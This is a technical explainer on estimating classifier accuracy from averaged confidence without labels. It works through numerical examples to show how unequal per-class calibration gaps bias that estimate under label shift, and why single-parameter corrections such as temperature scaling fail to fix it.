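# How unequal accuracy and calibration across classes bias averaged confidence under label shift

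## Averaged confidence, calibration and label shift

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "clear". Its accuracy on a data set is the share of examples that it labels correctly. Measuring accuracy requires the correct labels, which may not be available once the classifier is in use. Most classifiers also output a probability with each label, and the mean of these probabilities over a data set, called averaged confidence, can be used to estimate accuracy without the correct labels. The estimate can fail when the mix of classes changes, for instance when a disease becomes more common. Classifiers are usually more accurate on some classes than on others, and their probabilities often don't match those differences. The estimate can then be too high for some classes and too low for others, and errors that cancelled out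 in the old mix may not cancel out in the new one.

Labels for new data can be expensive, late or unavailable. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) describes a practitioner who wants to know how well an X-ray classifier will work on images from a new hospital. Radiologists could label a sample, but they would have to be paid again whenever the patients or the scanners changed. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a forecast of tomorrow's share price is easy to check a day later, while in many other uses the right answer arrives after a long delay or never. The older practice in such cases was to watch the inputs for changes, in the hope that these signalled changes in accuracy. But inputs often change without affecting accuracy, and the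 operator then retrains a model that was working well.

The source is the labelled data that the developers used to build and check the model. The target is the later, unlabelled data on which someone wants to know the model's accuracy.

### From softmax to averaged confidence

A neural-network classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of an example into probabilities that add up to one:

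$$\text{probability of class } j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{m} e^{z_m}}.$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model outputs the class with the highest probability as its label, and that highest probability, here 0.67, is its confidence. Write $s_i$ for the confidence on example $i$. The averaged confidence over $n$ examples is then

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

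Most papers on label-free accuracy estimation use averaged confidence as a baseline for a more elaborate method. Kivimäki and colleagues observe that none of the papers they reviewed explained this choice or worked out the baseline's theoretical properties. They set out to do so, and their result depends on calibration.

### Calibration and the unbiasedness result

Confidence is calibrated on a population of examples if, among all examples with confidence $s$, the model labels exactly the share $s$ correctly, for every value of $s$. Writing $S$ for the confidence on a randomly chosen example, and $C = 1$ if the model labels it correctly and $C = 0$ if not, the condition is

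$$P(C = 1 \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for all } s.$$

Calibration doesn't require high accuracy. A calibrated model with a confidence of 0.60 is wrong on 40% of such examples.

A model classifies 200 examples, 100 with confidence 0.9 and 100 with confidence 0.6, so its averaged confidence is 0.75. If it is right on 90 of the first hundred and 60 of the second, it is calibrated, and its accuracy is 150/200, also 0.75. If it is instead right on 80 of the first hundred and 60 of the second, its accuracy drops to 0.70 while its averaged confidence stays at 0.75.

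Now suppose the model is right on 80 of the first hundred examples, where its confidence is 0.9, and on 70 of the second hundred, where its confidence is 0.6. Its expected calibration error is 0.10. This common measure groups examples with similar confidence and averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy over the groups. Averaged confidence still equals the accuracy of 0.75, because the two errors have opposite signs and the groups are the same size. With 150 examples in the first group and 50 in the second, accuracy would be 0.775 and averaged confidence 0.825. Averaged confidence can therefore be right on a given data set without the model being calibrated, but if it is right only because errors cancel, it depends on the proportions of the groups.

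With calibration in hand, the proof that averaged confidence is unbiased takes one line:

$$E[S] = E\big[P(C = 1 \mid S)\big] = P(C = 1).$$

The first equality follows from the definition of calibration and the second from the law of total probability. The right-hand side is the model's accuracy on the population, and the mean of $S$ over a sample from that population has expectation $E[S]$.

Kivimäki and colleagues show that averaged confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy if the confidence is calibrated on the target distribution, the population from which the averaged examples are drawn. The estimate is also consistent, meaning that it approaches the true accuracy as the sample grows. For independent examples its variance is at most $1/(4n)$, so with 500 examples its standard deviation is at most 2.2 percentage points. They also assume independence to obtain confidence intervals,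 since the number of correct labels is then a sum of independent coin flips with known, unequal probabilities. They acknowledge that no real model is perfectly calibrated, and take the results to hold approximately when the calibration error is small. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves a related result for a finite data set with two classes. If the examples are split by predicted label and the probabilities are perfectly calibrated within each part, the mean probability of the predicted label equals the accuracy exactly.

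The theorem requires calibration on the target population, but developers have labels only for the source. They can therefore check or repair calibration only on the source, which doesn't guarantee calibration on the target. In a simulation, Kivimäki and colleagues drew artificial confidence scores and marked each prediction correct with probability equal to its score. When they changed the mix of scores so that accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%, averaged confidence matched the drop with no systematic error. But this procedure also guaranteed that the shifted data would be calibrated, so the experiment confirms the theorem without showing whether a trained model would stay calibrated through a comparable change.

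### Label shift and covariate shift

Whether it does depends on what changed. Here $x$ is an input and $y$ is its true class. Researchers single out two kinds of change, each defined by what stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, differs between source and target, while the probability of each class given the input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks from age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and a clinic with older patients adopts it. The clinic sees more high-risk patients, but a patient of a given age with given readings runs the same risk as before.

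Under label shift, also called prior probability shift or prevalence shift, the class proportions $P(y)$ change while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Moreo describes a classifier of lung X-rays at the outbreak of a pandemic. Viral pneumonia becomes far more common among the patients, but if this is purely a label shift, the lungs of patients with and without it look the same as before. Here $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the source and $q_k$ is its share in the target.

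The direction of cause and effect is a rough guide to which assumption fits. Covariate shift suits a model that predicts an effect from its causes, such as heart attacks from age and blood pressure. Label shift suits a model that predicts a cause from its effects, as Tasche (2017) also notes in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*. An example is predicting pneumonia from a shadow on an X-ray. A change in class proportions also changes the overall mix of inputs, and the two terms are sometimes confused. For example, Moreo cites a calibration method for data with a few common and many rare classes. Its inventors describe their setting as covariate shift, although only the class proportions had changed.

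In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable only if the assumptions about the shift uniquely determine the target's $P(y \mid x)$. In their example, the inputs of two classes follow overlapping bell curves, and the target mixes those curves in a new ratio. Label shift and covariate shift fit the target inputs equally well, so unlabelled data alone can't distinguish them, but they imply different error rates for the same classifier. A method that estimates accuracy correctly under one assumption must therefore be wrong under the other.

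A model whose probabilities equal the true $P(y \mid x)$ at every input stays calibrated under covariate shift, because $P(y \mid x)$ doesn't change. Label shift changes $P(y \mid x)$, so even this model loses its calibration. Kivimäki and colleagues tested trained classifiers only under covariate shift.

### What label shift leaves unchanged and what it changes

Once training is over, a classifier is normally a fixed function: the same input always produces the same logits, the same label and the same confidence. If the inputs within a class keep their distribution, then anything computed from each input by a fixed rule keeps its distribution within that class too. Moreo takes this from a lemma of Lipton and colleagues and applies it both to predicted labels and to predicted probabilities. (It would fail for a model that adjusts itself to each new batch of data.)

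Class accuracy and class confidence are therefore the same in source and target, apart from sampling noise. The class accuracy $a_k$, also known as recall, is the share of true members of class $k$ that the model labels correctly. The class confidence $c_k$ is the mean confidence on true members of class $k$, whatever label the model gives them. Accuracy and averaged confidence on the target are averages of these values, weighted by the target's class proportions. How much the difference between them changes from source to target depends on how the gap between $c_k$ and $a_k$ varies across classes.

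Many other quantities do change, as the table below shows for an invented X-ray classifier. The classifier labels 80% of pneumonia patients and 95% of clear patients correctly, and the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 10% to 40%. Precision is the share of examples with a given predicted label that belong to that class.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 10% | 40% |
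| Class accuracy, pneumonia | 80% | 80% |
| Class accuracy, clear | 95% | 95% |
| X-rays labelled "pneumonia" | 12.5% | 35% |
| Precision of "pneumonia" | 64% | 91.4% |
| Precision of "clear" | 97.7% | 87.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 93.5% | 89% |

The model and the appearance of the disease haven't changed, but the model's "pneumonia" predictions are now correct much more often, and its "clear" predictions are correct less often. Overall accuracy has fallen because the class on which the model does worse now makes up a larger share of cases.

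The same thing happens to a given level of confidence. Bayes' rule, in the form that Tasche uses for two classes, makes the dependence on class proportions explicit:

$$P(\text{pneumonia} \mid x) = \frac{p_1 f_1(x)}{p_1 f_1(x) + p_2 f_2(x)}.$$

Here $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ are the densities of X-rays like $x$ among pneumonia patients and clear patients, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the source proportions of the two classes. Label shift changes these proportions to $q_1$ and $q_2$ but does not change the densities. In the example, the population odds of pneumonia rise from 1:9 to 4:6, so the odds of pneumonia for every X-ray rise sixfold.

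Suppose the model's probabilities were right on the source. An X-ray labelled "pneumonia" with confidence 0.80 had odds of 4 to 1 for pneumonia. On the target the odds are 24 to 1, so the label is right 96% of the time and the confidence is too low. An X-ray labelled "clear" with confidence 0.80 had odds of 1 to 4 for pneumonia. On the target the odds are 6 to 4, so the label is right only 40% of the time and the confidence is much too high.

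### Three corrections fitted on source data

Averaged confidence often differs from accuracy even on source data, because modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Of the several ways to correct it with labelled source data, three recur in the literature on label-free accuracy estimation. Below, $A_{\text{src}}$ is the accuracy on held-out source data, $\bar{s}_{\text{src}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{tgt}}$ are the averaged confidence on source and target, and $\hat{A}_{\text{tgt}}$ is the estimate of target accuracy that a correction produces.

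Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$s_i(T) = \max_j \frac{e^{z_{ij}/T}}{\sum_m e^{z_{im}/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. Neither changes the order of the logits, so the predicted label stays the same. With $T = 2$, the logits of 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give a confidence of 0.51 instead of 0.67. The usual method is to choose the $T$ that makes the source labels most probable. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, instead choose the $T$ that brings averaged confidence on the source as close as possible to $A_{\text{src}}$. In either case, the estimate is the average rescaled confidence on the target.

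Difference of confidences, which Guillory and colleagues introduced, takes the change in averaged confidence as a measure of the change in accuracy. The constant-offset version assumes that the two change by the same amount:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{tgt}} = A_{\text{src}} - (\bar{s}_{\text{src}} - \bar{s}_{\text{tgt}}).$$

This amounts to subtracting the source's overconfidence from the target's averaged confidence, so on a calibrated source it leaves averaged confidence as it is. The regression version learns how much accuracy changes for each point of confidence. *Shapley-Guided Utility Learning for Effective Graph Inference Data Valuation* (2025) gives it with a single slope $\beta$:

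$$\hat{A}_{\text{tgt}} = A_{\text{src}} + \beta\,(\bar{s}_{\text{tgt}} - \bar{s}_{\text{src}}).$$

Learning the slope requires labelled data sets that have already shifted. Guillory and colleagues mostly used images with artificial blur, noise and similar corruptions. These images keep their original labels.

Average thresholded confidence, from Garg and colleagues, counts examples above a cut-off $t$ and ignores how far above it they lie. The fit picks $t$ so that the share of source examples with confidence above $t$ equals $A_{\text{src}}$. The estimate is the share of the $n$ target examples above the same cut-off:

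$$\hat{A}_{\text{tgt}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i > t],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Garg and colleagues also use a variant that replaces confidence with negative entropy, a score that takes in all the class probabilities and is highest when one class has nearly all of the probability.

To compare the last two methods, suppose source accuracy is 0.90 and averaged confidence is 0.94 on the source and 0.91 on the target. The constant offset gives an estimate of 0.87, and a regression with a slope of 1.5 gives 0.855. If 84% of target examples exceed the cut-off that 90% of source examples exceed, average thresholded confidence gives 0.84. In its standard form, each method applies the same fitted temperature, offset, slope or cut-off to every class. Li and colleagues also fit versions with a separate value for each predicted class.

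## How differences between classes turn into bias

The error of averaged confidence on a shifted target depends on how much each class has grown or shrunk, and on how far the model's confidence on members of that class exceeds its accuracy on them. Let $A_{\text{tgt}}$ be the true accuracy on the target. In terms of the class accuracies $a_k$ and class confidences $c_k$ introduced earlier,

$$A_{\text{tgt}} = \sum_k q_k a_k, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{tgt}} = \sum_k q_k c_k.$$

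Subtracting accuracy from averaged confidence leaves

$$\bar{s}_{\text{tgt}} - A_{\text{tgt}} = \sum_k q_k g_k, \qquad g_k = c_k - a_k.$$

The true-class gap $g_k$ is positive when the model is overconfident on members of class $k$ and negative when it is underconfident on them.

This sum holds for any data set, as long as we use that data set's own $a_k$ and $c_k$. Under label shift, the gaps are also the same on the target as on the source. This follows from the lemma mentioned earlier, which Lipton, Wang and Smola proved in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). Garg and colleagues weight classes in the same way to express the target error under label shift. They multiply each source mistake on class $k$ by $q_k/p_k$ and average over the source.

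On the source, the same sum has weights $p_k$. The error on the target is therefore the error on the source plus a term for the change in class proportions:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{tgt}} - A_{\text{tgt}} = (\bar{s}_{\text{src}} - A_{\text{src}}) + \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\, g_k.$$

If averaged confidence equals accuracy on the source, the bracket is zero and the bias is $\sum_k (q_k - p_k) g_k$. Each class contributes its change in share times its gap. The estimate is too high when classes with positive gaps gain share from classes with negative gaps.

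The estimate is right at every mix only if all the gaps are zero, because a target made up entirely of class $k$ has a bias of exactly $g_k$. At a particular mix, the classes' contributions to the bias may still cancel. With two classes and a correct source estimate, the bias is $(q_2 - p_2)(g_2 - g_1)$, so any change in proportions produces an error unless the gaps are equal, in which case both are zero. With three or more classes, some changes in the mix produce no bias even when the gaps differ.

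The formula also bounds the bias. Let $D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - p_k|$ be the share of the data that would have to change class to turn the source mix into the target mix. Moving one percent of the data from class $j$ to class $k$ changes the bias by one percent of $g_k - g_j$. The bias therefore can't exceed $D$ times the difference between the largest and smallest gaps. If a fifth of the data moves and the gaps run from $-0.02$ to $+0.13$, the bias is at most 3 percentage points.

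Unequal accuracy across classes doesn't bias averaged confidence if the model's mean confidence on each class equals its accuracy on that class. Suppose the X-ray classifier described earlier has a mean confidence of 0.80 on pneumonia patients and 0.95 on clear ones, equal to its accuracy on each. When pneumonia becomes more common, averaged confidence and accuracy both fall from 93.5% to 89%. The classifier would have these class means if it gave 0.76 to every X-ray it labels "pneumonia" and 0.96 to every X-ray it labels "clear". On the source, those labels are right 64% and 97.7% of the time, so the classifier isn't calibrated there, but its averaged confidence equals its accuracy at any mix of the two classes. Averaged confidence can be biased even when accuracy is the same on every class. If a model is right on 90% of both classes with mean confidences of 0.95 and 0.85, the estimate is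 correct at 50/50 and 4 points too high when the first class makes up 90% of the data.

The identity can be used only if every class in the target also occurs in the source, because measuring a class's gap requires labelled examples of it. Lipton and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. If the inputs within a class also change, so that the gap on the target is $g'_k$ instead of $g_k$, the error gains the term $\sum_k q_k (g'_k - g_k)$, which can't be measured from source data.

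### A calibrated model that becomes biased

Nothing so far rules out that good calibration on the source makes the gaps vanish. A small example shows that it doesn't. Class A makes up 90% of the source and class B 10%. The model's only input is a signal with two possible readings, "A" and "B". The reading is "A" for 95% of the members of A, but also for 40% of the members of B. Out of 1,000 source examples:

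| | Reading "A" | Reading "B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class A | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| True class B | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

Suppose the model outputs the exact class probabilities for the source. After a reading of "A" it gives class A a probability of 855/895, or 0.955. After a reading of "B" it gives class B a probability of 60/105, or 0.571. It labels 855 + 60 = 915 of the 1,000 examples correctly, so its accuracy is 0.915. Its averaged confidence is $0.895 \times 0.955 + 0.105 \times 0.571$, which is also 0.915.

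On the source, the model in the example satisfies all three forms of calibration described here, including the strictest. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) ranks calibration of the top confidence alone as the weakest form, and calibration of each class's score as a stronger one. Full-vector calibration is stronger still. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) define it as requiring that, among examples with the same vector of probabilities, the frequency of each class equals its probability in the vector. They note that with two classes, this is equivalent to calibration of each class's score.

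Its true-class gaps are nevertheless far from zero:

$$c_A = 0.95 \times 0.955 + 0.05 \times 0.571 = 0.936, \qquad g_A = 0.936 - 0.95 = -0.014,$$

$$c_B = 0.40 \times 0.955 + 0.60 \times 0.571 = 0.725, \qquad g_B = 0.725 - 0.60 = +0.125.$$

The problem comes from the 40 members of B whose reading is "A". The model mislabels all of them with its highest confidence.

At the source proportions, $0.9 \times (-0.014)$ and $0.1 \times 0.125$ cancel. The following table varies only the class proportions, with the model and the signal fixed. The last three columns are rounded and in percentage points.

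| Share of B | Accuracy | Averaged confidence | $q_A g_A$ | $q_B g_B$ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.947 | 0.934 | −1.37 | +0.12 | −1.25 |
| 10% (source) | 0.915 | 0.915 | −1.25 | +1.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.775 | 0.831 | −0.69 | +6.25 | +5.55 |
| 90% | 0.635 | 0.746 | −0.14 | +11.25 | +11.11 |

When B grows from 10% to 50%, its contribution rises from 1.25 to 6.25 points, while the contribution of A, which used to offset it, shrinks to 0.69. Averaged confidence falls from 0.915 to 0.831, so someone watching it would notice that accuracy had dropped, but would estimate the drop at 8 points when it is really 14.

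If the mix moves towards A instead, averaged confidence becomes too low, but the errors are small. Even a target with no B gives an underestimate of only 1.4 points, compared with an overestimate of 12.5 points for a target with no A.

The same thing happens when people estimate how common a class is by counting the examples that a classifier assigns to it. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, concluded that this unadjusted count can work if the classifier is calibrated on the training data, meaning that the predicted and true numbers agree, and if the class proportions stay the same or nearly so. In the example, the model labels 105 of the 1,000 source examples as B, close to the true 100, because 45 false alarms roughly offset 40 misses. At 50/50, 25 false alarms and 200 misses per 1,000 give a count of 325, far below the true 500.

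### Where the gaps come from

Each member of class $k$ affects the gap in one of two ways. If the model labels it correctly, its confidence falls short of 1 by some amount, which lowers the gap. If the model labels it wrongly, the whole of the confidence is excess, which raises the gap. With $r_k$ for the mean confidence on the correctly labelled members and $w_k$ for the mean confidence on the mislabelled ones,

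$$g_k = (1 - a_k)\, w_k - a_k (1 - r_k).$$

This holds with or without calibration. For class B in the example, it gives $0.40 \times 0.955 - 0.60 \times 0.429 = 0.125$, as before.

The formula shows why classes with low accuracy tend to have positive gaps. Suppose the model has the same mean confidence $r$ on its correct answers in every class, and the same mean confidence $w$ on its wrong ones. Then $c_k = w + (r - w)\,a_k$, so a class with accuracy 10 points lower has confidence only $10 \times (r - w)$ points lower. When the class mix changes, averaged confidence therefore changes by only $r - w$ times as much as accuracy. With $r = 0.95$ and $w = 0.75$, that is one fifth as much. The two would change equally only if $r = 1$ and $w = 0$, but $w$ cannot be zero because confidence is the highest of the class probabilities.

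Under full-vector calibration, the gap also follows from the model's outputs alone, without any labels. Let $f_k$ be the probability that the model gives class $k$, $S$ its confidence, and $\mathbf{1}\{\text{predicted } k\}$ an indicator that equals 1 if the model labels the example $k$ and 0 otherwise. All expectations are over the source. The confidence that falls on true members of class $k$ is

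$$p_k c_k = E\big[S \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{true class } k\}\big] = E[S f_k],$$

because, among examples with the same probability vector, $S$ is constant and a share $f_k$ of them belongs to class $k$. The correct labels in class $k$ add up to

$$p_k a_k = E\big[f_k \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{predicted } k\}\big] = E\big[S \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{predicted } k\}\big],$$

because $f_k$ is the confidence whenever the model predicts $k$. The difference is

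$$p_k g_k = E\big[S\,(f_k - \mathbf{1}\{\text{predicted } k\})\big].$$

Examples that the model labels as something else contribute $S f_k$, which is never negative. Examples that it labels $k$ contribute $-S(1 - S)$, which is never positive. A class therefore has a positive gap if the model often gives it some probability but seldom predicts it. The right-hand side sums to zero over all classes because the $f_k$ add up to one and the model predicts exactly one class. Calibration guarantees that the gaps cancel at the source proportions, but it doesn't require any single gap to be zero.

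With two classes, the formula reduces to a comparison between the two labels. An example labelled A contributes $-S(1-S)$ to $p_A g_A$ and $+S(1-S)$ to $p_B g_B$, and an example labelled B does the reverse. The quantity $S(1-S)$ is the variance of a coin flip with probability $S$, and measures how uncertain the model is whether its label is right. In the example,

$$0.895 \times 0.955 \times 0.045 = 0.0382 \quad \text{for label A}, \qquad 0.105 \times 0.571 \times 0.429 = 0.0257 \quad \text{for label B}.$$

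The difference is 0.0125. Dividing it by each class's share gives $g_A = -0.0125/0.9 = -0.014$ and $g_B = 0.0125/0.1 = 0.125$, the values found earlier by direct counting. The rarer class has the larger gap because the same quantity is spread over a ninth as many examples.

A class's rarity doesn't determine the sign of its gap. Suppose the signal reads "B" for 99% of the members of B and 10% of the members of A, like a screening test with few misses and many false alarms. With the same 90/10 source, a reading of "B" comes from 99 members of B and 90 members of A per 1,000 examples, so the model labels these examples B with a confidence of only 0.524. On members of B, its accuracy is 0.99 and its mean confidence is 0.529, so the gap is $-0.46$. At 50/50, the model's overall accuracy is 0.945 and its averaged confidence is 0.740, so the estimate is about 20 points too low, even though the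 rare class has grown just as it did in the first example.

A model that has learned nothing is the other extreme. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention that a predictor which gives every input the overall class proportions is perfectly calibrated. If the source is 90% A and 10% B, this predictor labels everything A with confidence 0.9, and its accuracy is 0.9. The gaps (confidence minus accuracy) are $-0.1$ for A and $+0.9$ for B, so at 50/50 averaged confidence is still 0.9 but accuracy falls to 0.5.

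Podkopaev and Ramdas also construct an example to show that label shift destroys calibration, though averaged confidence still matches accuracy in it. The inputs of the two classes form bell-shaped clouds in the plane, mirrored through the origin. The source has equal numbers of both classes, while the second class makes up 80% of the target. In the target, an input with even odds under the exact source probabilities therefore belongs to the second class 80% of the time. But because the clouds are mirror images and the source is balanced, the two labels carry the same uncertainty, and the gap between averaged confidence and accuracy is zero for both classes. Accuracy and averaged confidence are both about 0.89 at every mix. Predictions of the growing class are right more often than their confidence implies and predictions of the shrinking class less often, and the two errors always cancel.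 Label shift can therefore invalidate the probability of a class without biasing averaged confidence, because the bias also requires an asymmetry between the classes.

### Overconfident or underconfident on the minority class

In the first example, the model is overconfident on the minority class B by 12.5 points. Papers on imbalanced data often state the opposite. *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained on imbalanced data as "under-confident on samples predicted as the minority classes" and overconfident on samples predicted as the majority classes.

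The word that matters in the quotation is "predicted". Li and colleagues group examples by the label that the model gives them, whereas the true-class gap groups them by the class to which they belong. What they call the accuracy of a class is, by their formula, its precision. The contingency table of the first example at 50/50, again per 1,000 examples, shows how both descriptions can be correct:

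| | Labelled A (confidence 0.955) | Labelled B (confidence 0.571) | True-class gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class A | 475 | 25 | −0.014 |
| True class B | 200 | 300 | +0.125 |
| Precision | 0.704 | 0.923 | |
| Predicted-class gap | +0.252 | −0.352 | |

The model labels 675 examples A, and 475 of these are correct. Precision is therefore 0.704 against a confidence of 0.955, so predictions of the old majority class are heavily overconfident. Of the 325 examples it labels B, 300 are correct, which gives a precision of 0.923 against a confidence of 0.571. Predictions of the old minority class are therefore heavily underconfident. Within class B, the model is overconfident only on the 200 examples it labels A. Grouping by prediction counts those 200 as errors for label A, not label B, so label B's precision is higher than its confidence.

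Weighting the predicted-class gaps by the share of each label gives the same bias as before, $0.675 \times 0.252 - 0.325 \times 0.352 = 0.056$. Either grouping can describe the error on a given data set, but label shift changes the predicted-class gaps and not the true-class gaps. Both predicted-class gaps are exactly zero on the source, so a developer who checked each label's calibration there would find no sign of the problem.

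The difference also helps to explain the pattern that Li and colleagues describe. In one of their main tests, they train on a version of the image collection CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has a hundred times as many images as the rarest. They leave the validation and test sets unchanged, with equal numbers of every class, so the minority classes already make up a larger share of the validation set than of the training set. A model whose probabilities suited the training mix would show this pattern on the validation set, as the example does at 50/50. Real networks have other sources of miscalibration too, so this may not be the whole explanation.

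Treating each label separately doesn't avoid the problem. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), on monitoring safety classifiers, averages scores separately for each verdict, but each average still depends on calibration on current traffic. In the example, the mean confidence for label A is right on the source but 25 points too high at 50/50, even though the overall estimate is off by less than 6 points.

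### A balanced source with one hard class

The bias doesn't require an imbalanced source like the one in the first example. In another example, ten classes each make up a tenth of the source. On one hard class, the model's accuracy is 0.50 and its mean confidence is 0.80. On each of the other nine, its accuracy is 0.95 and its mean confidence is 0.917. These figures would result if the model's mean confidence on every class were 0.93 when it was right and 0.67 when it was wrong.

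The gap of the hard class is $+0.30$ and that of each easy class is $-0.033$. On the source, nine small underestimates offset one large overestimate, and accuracy and averaged confidence are both 0.905. If the hard class then grows to half of the target, accuracy falls to

$$0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.725,$$

while averaged confidence falls only to

$$0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.917 = 0.858.$$

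The estimate is 13 points too high. Accuracy has dropped by 18 points, but averaged confidence has dropped by fewer than 5. The drop in confidence is a fraction $r - w = 0.26$ of the drop in accuracy, as in the earlier formula.

The size of the change in class proportions doesn't reliably predict the error. If one easy class grew from 10% to 82% and the other eight shrank to 1% each, with the hard class still at 10%, the bias would be zero because all nine easy classes have the same gap. That change is much larger than the one that produced the 13-point error. If the hard class disappeared instead, the estimate would be 3.3 points too low.

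### Why one parameter isn't enough

The corrections introduced earlier all replace the confidence of each example with an adjusted score and then average the scores. The identity applies to them as well. If $h_k$ is the mean adjusted score on true members of class $k$, the bias on the target is $\sum_k q_k (h_k - a_k)$. When a developer chooses one parameter to make the average match source accuracy, the result satisfies

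$$\sum_k p_k (h_k - a_k) = 0.$$

This is one equation, but for the estimate to be right at every class mix, $h_k = a_k$ must hold for each of the $K$ classes, which gives $K$ equations. A single parameter could satisfy them all only by coincidence.

The constant offset of Guillory and colleagues fails because it subtracts the same number from every confidence, which lowers every gap equally and leaves the differences between the gaps the same. It removes the error already present on the source but does not change $\sum_k (q_k - p_k) g_k$. In both worked examples the source error is zero, so the offset changes nothing.

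The regression version can do better when there are only two classes. In the example with classes A and B, each percentage point that B gains lowers accuracy by 0.35 points and averaged confidence by 0.21 points, so a slope of 1.66 would give the right accuracy at every mix. To learn that slope, a developer would need labelled data with a different mix, because the source data provide only one of the two equations needed. There is no reason to expect a slope learned from blurred or noisy images to equal 1.66. With three or more classes, the correct slope generally depends on which classes grow.

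A single temperature applies to every class, even when the classes need opposite corrections. In the first example, the model is underconfident on members of A, and a temperature of about 0.89 would raise their mean confidence to the required 0.95. It is overconfident on members of B, and a temperature of about 3.3 would lower their mean confidence to the required 0.60. Matching overall confidence to accuracy on the source gives a temperature of 1, because the two already agree. Choosing the temperature that makes the source labels most probable also gives 1, because the model's probabilities are already the true ones. A temperature of 1.5 would make the estimate correct when the classes are split 50/50, but 6.5 points too low on the source, and a developer without target labels would have no reason to choose it.

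Average thresholded confidence underestimates accuracy after the shift. The example has only two confidence values, and the cut-off that best matches the source accuracy of 0.915 lies between them. The estimate is then the share of examples labelled A, which is 0.895 on the source, or 2 points too low, and 0.675 at 50/50, or 10 points too low. The mismatch on the source arises because there are only two confidence values. A developer could remove it by counting a random 19% of the lower-confidence examples as above the cut-off, but the estimate at 50/50 would then be 0.737, still nearly 4 points too low. Averaged confidence and the thresholded version can therefore both be right on the same source and then err in opposite directions after the shift.

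Li and colleagues express the limitation of one parameter in a formula of their own. They fit a shared parameter to a group of classes by minimising the absolute value of

$$\sum_{j \in \text{group}} N_j\,(\text{mean adjusted confidence}_j - \text{precision}_j),$$

where $N_j$ is the number of validation examples that the model labels $j$. When the group contains all the classes, this is the ordinary global fit, and an excess for one label can pay for a deficit in another. On their imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, they find that global temperature scaling achieves the overall match while predictions of majority classes remain overconfident and those of minority classes underconfident.

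When each group contains a single class, the fit solves one equation per predicted class, but zero bias at every class mix requires equations for the true classes. In the example with classes A and B, confidence already equals precision for both predicted labels on the source. Fitting a separate offset or temperature for each label therefore changes nothing, and the estimate at a 50/50 mix is still 0.831.

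## What calibration would have to hold for each class

Calibration checks compare a stated probability with an observed frequency, and they differ in how they first group the examples. Four groupings are common in the literature. In the example with classes A and B, the model passes all four checks on the source, but averaged confidence becomes inaccurate when the class mix changes. For plain averaging to be right at every mix, the model must meet a fifth condition, derived earlier, that the true-class gap is zero for every class.

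### Five conditions compared

Let $f_k$ be the probability the model gives class $k$, $f$ the vector of these probabilities, $S$ the confidence, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class and $Y$ the true class. Each requirement below must hold for every class $k$ and every value the model outputs.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | $P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid S = s) = s$ |
| Class-wise calibration | $P(Y = k \mid f_k = s) = s$ |
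| Calibration within each predicted class | $P(Y = k \mid \hat{Y} = k,\ S = s) = s$ |
| Full-vector calibration | $P(Y = k \mid f = v) = v_k$ |
| Zero true-class gaps | $E[S \mid Y = k] = a_k$ |

Confidence calibration guarantees little about any particular label. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) imagine a model that diagnoses half of patients with disease 1 and the other half with disease 2, always with confidence 0.6. Diagnoses of disease 1 are right 20% of the time, and diagnoses of disease 2 are always right. Accuracy over all patients is 0.6, so the confidence is calibrated, but it is 0.4 too high for diagnoses of disease 1 and 0.4 too low for diagnoses of disease 2. Gupta and Ramdas therefore propose calibration within each predicted class, which they call top-label calibration.

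Class-wise calibration applies to the probability a model assigns to class $k$, whether or not the model predicts $k$. With three or more classes, it doesn't guarantee that averaged confidence equals accuracy, even on the source data. Suppose a model outputs the three sets of probabilities below equally often, with each set assigned to the classes in every possible order.

| Model's probabilities | True frequencies |
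|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.00 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |

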